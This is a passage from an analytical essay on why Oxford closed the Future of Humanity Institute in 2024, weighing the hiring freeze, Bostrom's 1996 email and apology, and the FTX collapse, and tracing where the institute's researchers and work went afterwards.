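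Critics objected most to that last point. Bostrom had rejected the email's tone and its slur, but he had not plainly said that its central claim was false. They also disliked his opening explanation that he was publishing the email to get ahead of people who might use it in "smear campaigns". Sandberg made matters worse by writing that the email had become "significantly more offensive in the current cultural context". Someone who had been a student in Britain in the mid-1990s replied that it was just as offensive then. Gebru thought the apology and Sandberg's defence were worse than the email, because both men knew the public would read them. Some FHI staff disapproved too, and one former member told Ough the apology was "insensitive".

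These are fair criticisms of the apology. Torres went further and found it hard to avoid the conclusion that Bostrom still believed white people were more intelligent, and the Center for Genetics and Society wrote that he "apparently" did. Both inferred this from what he left out. He might have written the same apology because he wanted to stay out of a scientific argument, though an apology for this email was a poor place to do that.

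### The suspension and the finding

The university suspended Bostrom while it and the Faculty investigated, and he could not contact his colleagues or do any FHI work. According to Ough, staff asked the university about the institute's future, but the university refused to discuss it because that was a matter for the director. The university had barred the director from his job, so FHI had nobody who could speak for it. An acting director would have solved this problem, but Ough's account mentions none.

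In August 2023 a representative of the university told Bostrom that it did not think he was racist or held racist opinions. The university also considered his apology sincere, and he went back to work. Ough quotes the finding but does not explain how the investigators reached it, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thought the apology evasive. The finding matters more for judging Oxford, because the university could not fairly have used the email as a reason to close FHI after investigating it and deciding in Bostrom's favour.

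### Did the email cause the closure?

The case for linking Bostrom's email to the closure rests mostly on timing. Within a few months of his return, the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The scandal had damaged FHI's reputation, which gave a faculty that already found the institute troublesome another reason to want it closed. Despite the official finding in Bostrom's favour, his colleagues in the Faculty could still have held the email against him.

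However, the email cannot have started the conflict, because the freeze began more than two years before the email became public. Someone who was consulted about FHI's future in a review before the scandal wrote in the forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday* that relations with the university were "already highly dysfunctional" by then. The same person thought the scandal could not have helped FHI win allies in Oxford.

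Bostrom asked the university whether the email had anything to do with the closure, and he told Ough that the answer was no. Oxford has not contradicted him. But the denial is only limited evidence, because Oxford had good reason to say no even if the email had played a part. It had just cleared Bostrom, and it would have been unwise to tell him that it was closing his institute over the same offence. Bostrom also had a reason to prefer blaming the bureaucracy.

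Gossip among people who knew FHI also suggests that the email wasn't the cause. When a commenter on *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down* asked whether the email had led to the closure, another replied, "I don't believe so". That commenter had heard that the trouble came largely from FHI's attempt to grow by hiring many junior people, and from a bureaucracy so fussy that it told staff to remove plants because the university could not commit to watering them. A third person, who seemed to know more, called this account misleading or at best a small part of the story, but did not say what the rest was.

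The email probably made an already likely closure somewhat more likely. By January 2023 FHI had been unable to hire freely for two years and had lost many of its staff. Ord said at the institute's farewell gathering that its death had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. If he was right, FHI would probably have closed even if nobody had found the email, though perhaps later.

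### The FTX collapse

Two months before the email became public, FHI's allies had suffered a different scandal. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a prominent effective altruist who planned to give large sums to longtermist causes. In the summer of 2022, people from Trajan House, including FHI staff, travelled back and forth to his base in the Bahamas. Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved. FTX collapsed that November, and Bankman-Fried turned out to have committed an enormous fraud.

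The Center for Genetics and Society wrote that it was not "much of a stretch" to think this had affected Oxford's attitude to FHI. The guess is reasonable, but the group offered no evidence for it. FTX collapsed about two years after the freeze began, so the collapse cannot explain the original dispute either.

The Global Priorities Institute, under the same Faculty, was at least as exposed to embarrassment over FTX as FHI was, since it employed Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism and a friend of Bankman-Fried. It stayed open for more than two and a half years after FTX collapsed, which suggests that embarrassment alone was not enough to make the Faculty close an institute. The scandal may still have hurt FHI more, because FHI had fewer supporters in the Faculty to begin with.

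### The last chance of a rescue

Both scandals may have hurt FHI most outside the Faculty of Philosophy. To rescue FHI, the Faculty of Physics or a college would have had to accept an institute whose director was under investigation for a racist email and whose best-known allies had just been caught up in a fraud. It would also have become harder to win support for the plan to keep Bostrom as head of research under a new chief executive. While he was suspended, Bostrom could not take part in these negotiations.

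Whether the email ended FHI's talks with Physics depends on when Physics lost interest, and nobody has published that date. If it was before January 2023, the email made no difference to the plan. If the talks were still going well when the email came out, it may have ended FHI's best chance of survival. Ough says the rescue attempts took place during FHI's difficult last years, but not when or why the discussions with Physics ended.

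The answer would also affect how much Oxford is to blame. If a department declined to take on FHI after the scandal, that would have been understandable, and Bostrom would share the blame because of what he wrote. But FHI only needed a new department because of its conflict with the Faculty, which began before either scandal.

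## What was lost, and where the people and the work went

Fin Moorhouse, a young researcher who had worked with Toby Ord at FHI, wrote the most detailed tribute to the institute. In the forum discussion of Sandberg's report, he called FHI "staggeringly influential; more than many realise" and listed 14 ideas for which he thought it deserved significant credit. He also credited it with helping to start three fields: AI governance, biological risk reduction, and digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious or have interests of their own.

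One of the 14 ideas, the unilateralist's curse, shows the kind of work he meant. The curse arises when any one member of a group can do something that affects everybody, such as releasing dangerous information. Suppose 20 laboratories know how to make a virus, and publishing the method would do more harm than good. If each laboratory independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The harm will probably happen even though everyone means well and is usually right. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas argued in 2016 that people in this position should defer to the group. Sandberg writes in his report that it would be better still to build institutions that can coordinate them.

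Moorhouse's list is good evidence that FHI's researchers were original, but he gives FHI a little too much credit. The reading list on FHI's closing website marks Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk as "pre-FHI". Sandberg says that FHI was often not the only early group working on a topic, and that outside associates did much of the field-building. All 14 ideas had appeared by spring 2020, so the list is better evidence of what FHI had been before the freeze than of what it would have produced after 2024.

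Other admirers mourned FHI as a place. Olle Häggström, a Swedish professor of mathematical statistics, visited only twice, in 2012 and 2016, but remembered "a uniquely powerful and creative research environment". He removed "RIP" from his blog post's headline because he hoped that FHI's people and ideas would not rest. Another admirer joked online that in a thousand years people might remember Oxford only because FHI had been there.

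### Had FHI finished its work?

Carrick Flynn wrote that Oxford had killed FHI, but he said in the same comment that dozens of organisations and thousands of people were now carrying on its mission. "It is safe now," he wrote. He thought the mission had been in danger earlier, when FHI was mostly alone and its closure might have ended the whole effort.

Bostrom went further, writing on his website that the kind of work FHI was set up to do now had much broader support, and that FHI had "basically served out its purpose". He seems to have written this before 16 April 2024, because he added the news of the closure as an update. In the same passage he complained that the Faculty's bureaucracy had become stifling, so he may have been making the best of a bad situation. But he told Ough that the end came as a relief.

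Ord organised a farewell at the Holly Bush, an Oxford pub. Staff called the event FHI's "wake". In his eulogy, he said that FHI had far outlasted its original three years and that its offspring were alive and well. He thought perhaps nothing would replace the kind of organisation FHI had been, and that perhaps this was okay.

Sandberg was less willing to accept the timing. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), he wrote that FHI had closed "before its time", although he was glad it had not become "pointlessly self-perpetuating". A friend had suggested to him that every organisation should close after 20 years and start again if people still needed it. FHI closed after 19 years, and nobody at Oxford offered to restart it.

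These views conflict less than they seem to, because Flynn and Bostrom were mainly talking about the fields FHI had already started, which no longer needed it. Sandberg was also thinking of fields it had not started yet.

### Was the research any good?

Carla Zoe Cremer, a former research scholar, doubts that the end of FHI's work was such a loss. She told Ough that the work may have had an impact, but she considers much of it poor and possibly "harmful for understanding and acting on global risk".

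She mainly objects to sorting existential risks into separate categories, such as AI, pandemics and climate change. She thinks researchers should study the overall level of risk in society and the institutions that raise it. Ough illustrates this with factory farming. Researchers who start from pandemics may recommend better protective equipment, but those who look at what causes outbreaks will notice that factory farms make them more common, and that the farms keep the profits while everyone shares the danger.

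According to Ough, people from FHI usually reply that looking upstream is valid but unlikely to produce quick results, especially for a small institution. This is a reasonable defence of how FHI spent its time, but a weaker answer to the charge that its categories led people to misunderstand the risks, because other researchers and funders adopted those categories too.

Cremer also called Bostrom's leadership autocratic and said he disregarded signs that things were going wrong at FHI. She thinks stubbornness may help a philosopher but harm the head of an institute that has to survive in a political setting. Owen Cotton-Barratt made a similar complaint about Bostrom's management, though he admired the research.

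Sandberg partly agrees with her about the ideas. He wrote that if FHI had an intellectual failing, it was probably that its members shared a model of the world that needed more constant challenge. He therefore hopes for more organisations like FHI whose views differ from one another's. If he is right, the field may be healthier with FHI's former staff spread across several organisations.

Seth Baum, who works at a think tank on catastrophic risk, gave Ough a more favourable view of FHI. He thought Bostrom's picture of a single AI system breaking out and taking over the world had become outdated, because AI seemed to be developing into many systems. But he was reluctant to call the forecast a mistake, and said AI might yet change direction and make FHI's ideas look correct again. He also praised FHI for backing up its fame with serious research.

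*Superintelligence*, FHI's best-known book, may have helped speed up the technology it warned about. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, called the book the best thing he had seen on AI risk. Ough suggests that people like Altman might have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Bostrom says it is too early to tell whether FHI did good or harm overall.

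### Where the people went

Bostrom now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit he founded. Macrostrategy is his term for the study of how present-day actions may affect humanity's long-term future. His *Curriculum Vitae* dates his position there from 2024. By September 2026 his press page, *Media resources and contact information*, gave his title as Director of Research and said he was working on another book, on an undisclosed topic.

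The nonprofit existed before Bostrom took his job there. The entry *Macrostrategy Research Initiative Limited* in Companies House, the official register of British companies, lists one director, Tobias Newberry, appointed on 7 August 2023. A forum commenter wrote that Newberry had spent a few years at FHI and the Global Priorities Institute. Oxford cleared Bostrom over the 1996 email that same month, and the Faculty decided on the contracts only later that year. Someone close to Bostrom was evidently preparing for a life outside Oxford before that decision, though registering a company did not commit Bostrom to leaving. He told Ough in 2024 that he'd had his "fill of academia".

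Sandberg stayed in the city of Oxford but began working more at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. He hoped its new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research would become something like FHI for northern Europe. Ough reports that Sandberg had joined the centre by 2025 and was finishing *Grand Futures*, a very long book on the physical limits of what advanced civilisations can achieve. He had started this research at FHI.

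Ord and Moorhouse were at Forethought by 2025, along with Will MacAskill. Forethought is an Oxford nonprofit, unaffiliated with the university, that studies the world's transition to superintelligent AI. Its staff page *Fin Moorhouse* lists several articles Moorhouse wrote there with MacAskill in 2025, including "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", and another he published in January 2026.

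Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer, was still working on AI governance and strategy in 2025. Stuart Armstrong, one of FHI's first technical AI safety researchers, had co-founded a start-up that is trying to build fundamentally safe AI and was its chief mathematician. Ough says FHI's researchers have largely ended up in the same field, and that dozens of former staff work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

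### The organisations that carried on

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is the clearest example of work that continued after leaving Oxford. Allan Dafoe, a professor who joined FHI in 2017, started it as a programme within the institute and wrote its first research agenda the following year. His colleagues then wrote a report on China's AI capabilities and a proposal for a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would share extreme profits with the rest of humanity. The team left Oxford in 2021, and by 2024 Sandberg considered GovAI one of the leading institutions in its field.

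Sandberg is not a neutral judge of a group that FHI created, but GovAI's departure clearly hurt Oxford more than it hurt research on AI governance. GovAI might also have left without the dispute, since FHI had always meant to let its fields become independent once they could support themselves. The Faculty's restrictions may have made GovAI leave sooner, or leave to escape them when it would otherwise have left on friendly terms.

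Replacing FHI as a whole has proved harder. Soon after the closure, people proposed an "FHI of the West" in Berkeley, California. In Sandberg's report, one FHI member warned that there is no "cookie-cutter template" for another FHI, because everything depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. The member thought that copying only the organisational structure would be a cargo cult, but that parts of FHI could be replicated, since its culture had spread and it had proved that such an institute was possible.

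FHI's nearest successor at Oxford may be the Human-Centered AI Lab, which promised a community for thinking about how AI could enhance "human flourishing". Ough writes that it sounded much like FHI, but with entirely new staff and far more attention to classical philosophy. The lab may do good work, but it hired none of the people who had made FHI unusual.

### The cost of the freeze and the cost of the closure

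Most of the people FHI lost had left before Oxford closed it. The governance team and Cotton-Barratt left in 2021, Tanya Singh in 2022, and Jan Kulveit, the Covid forecaster, in 2023. Bostrom, Sandberg, Ord and Drexler stayed to the end, and Lewis Hammond was still there in March 2024.

Sandberg blames the freeze for many of these losses, but by his own figures, many of the junior researchers would probably have left anyway. FHI extended only about 30% of its short contracts, so about seven in ten new researchers would have left within three years even without the freeze. Before the freeze, FHI replaced those who left. Sandberg admits that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

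The main loss from the freeze was therefore the people FHI never hired. Between late 2020 and 2024, when interest in AI grew enormously, FHI could rarely recruit. Nobody can say who would have come or what they would have written. Some of them presumably went to GovAI or other groups in the field, which would reduce the loss. But most of those groups had narrower aims than FHI, so a researcher there would have had less freedom to look for a new subject.

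How much the closure harmed research depends on what Oxford would have done instead. If the Faculty had kept the freeze in place, FHI would have gone on shrinking, and closing it spared the remaining staff a few more frustrating years. Most of the senior people who stayed to the end had resumed similar work by 2025, so on this comparison the closure itself did fairly little harm. If Oxford would otherwise have lifted the freeze in 2024, the closure ended FHI's chance to rebuild around Bostrom, Ord, Sandberg and Drexler when its subjects were more popular than ever.

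Ough instead compares what happened with a world in which FHI had never existed. He thinks that people would still have invented AI governance and considered whether AI systems could be conscious, but later and with less expertise. This is a plausible estimate of FHI's value over 19 years, but not of what was lost when Oxford closed it, because the closure didn't undo the influence FHI had already had.

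### What the successors may not replace

Sandberg misses the shared workplace most. FHI's main room in Littlegate House had whiteboards on most of its walls, and he often learned of new ideas by seeing them there. When he tried out a quick calculation in public, colleagues joined in, and some of these conversations became long collaborations. He loved the place, but his account is believable because FHI's papers often had authors from several disciplines.

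FHI had lost much of this before it closed. It moved to Trajan House during the pandemic, and the new office had no such room. Senior staff came in less often, boxes stood unopened for months, and by late 2022 the seminars were tailing off. Closing FHI prevented any revival, and the university would not let the building's other residents use the empty space.

The value of university standing is harder to measure. Bostrom's work with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no academic position, helped bring worries about AI into academic publishing. The UK parliament invited at least eight people from FHI to present their work. The Oxford name probably helped, but several of them were also recognised experts, and Bostrom and Ord had written well-known books. A new group without a university may find it harder to get people to consider a strange idea. This matters less for existential risk than it did in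 2005, because researchers at Cambridge and other universities now study it.

FHI also gave young people a way into the field. From 2018 it funded doctoral students at Oxford whose work was close to its own, in subjects including law, engineering, clinical medicine and zoology. The Research Scholars Programme started the same year, but the freeze stopped it from taking new scholars. An outside charity could pay for similar doctorates at Oxford, but it would find it harder to give students the regular contact they had at FHI with 40 or so people working on the same problems from other disciplines.

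Finally, FHI's researchers had unusual freedom to choose their subjects. They did not have to teach, and the pressure to publish in conventional journals fell over time. Sandberg once worked out on a whiteboard what music would be like if time had more than one dimension. This freedom also let FHI start a programme on digital minds, led by the philosopher Robert Long, when many people still thought the subject absurd. Long and his co-authors published a major report on AI consciousness in 2023, three years into the freeze, so the restrictions did not stop such work completely.

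Richard Chappell pointed out on the forum that the freedom had a drawback. Short contracts suited young researchers, but an established academic with a family would rarely give up a permanent job for one. An institute outside Oxford would not be bound by the university's rules on dismissal and could offer its staff more security.

AI companies and governments now pay for research on many of FHI's old subjects, but they have less reason to pay for whatever its staff would have thought of next. Some of the staff's curiosity has survived elsewhere. Ough expects Sandberg's work at the Mimir Center to be as varied as it was at FHI. Moorhouse, who studied space governance at FHI, published an article at Forethought in December 2025 on how space debris might be used to stop others from launching rockets.
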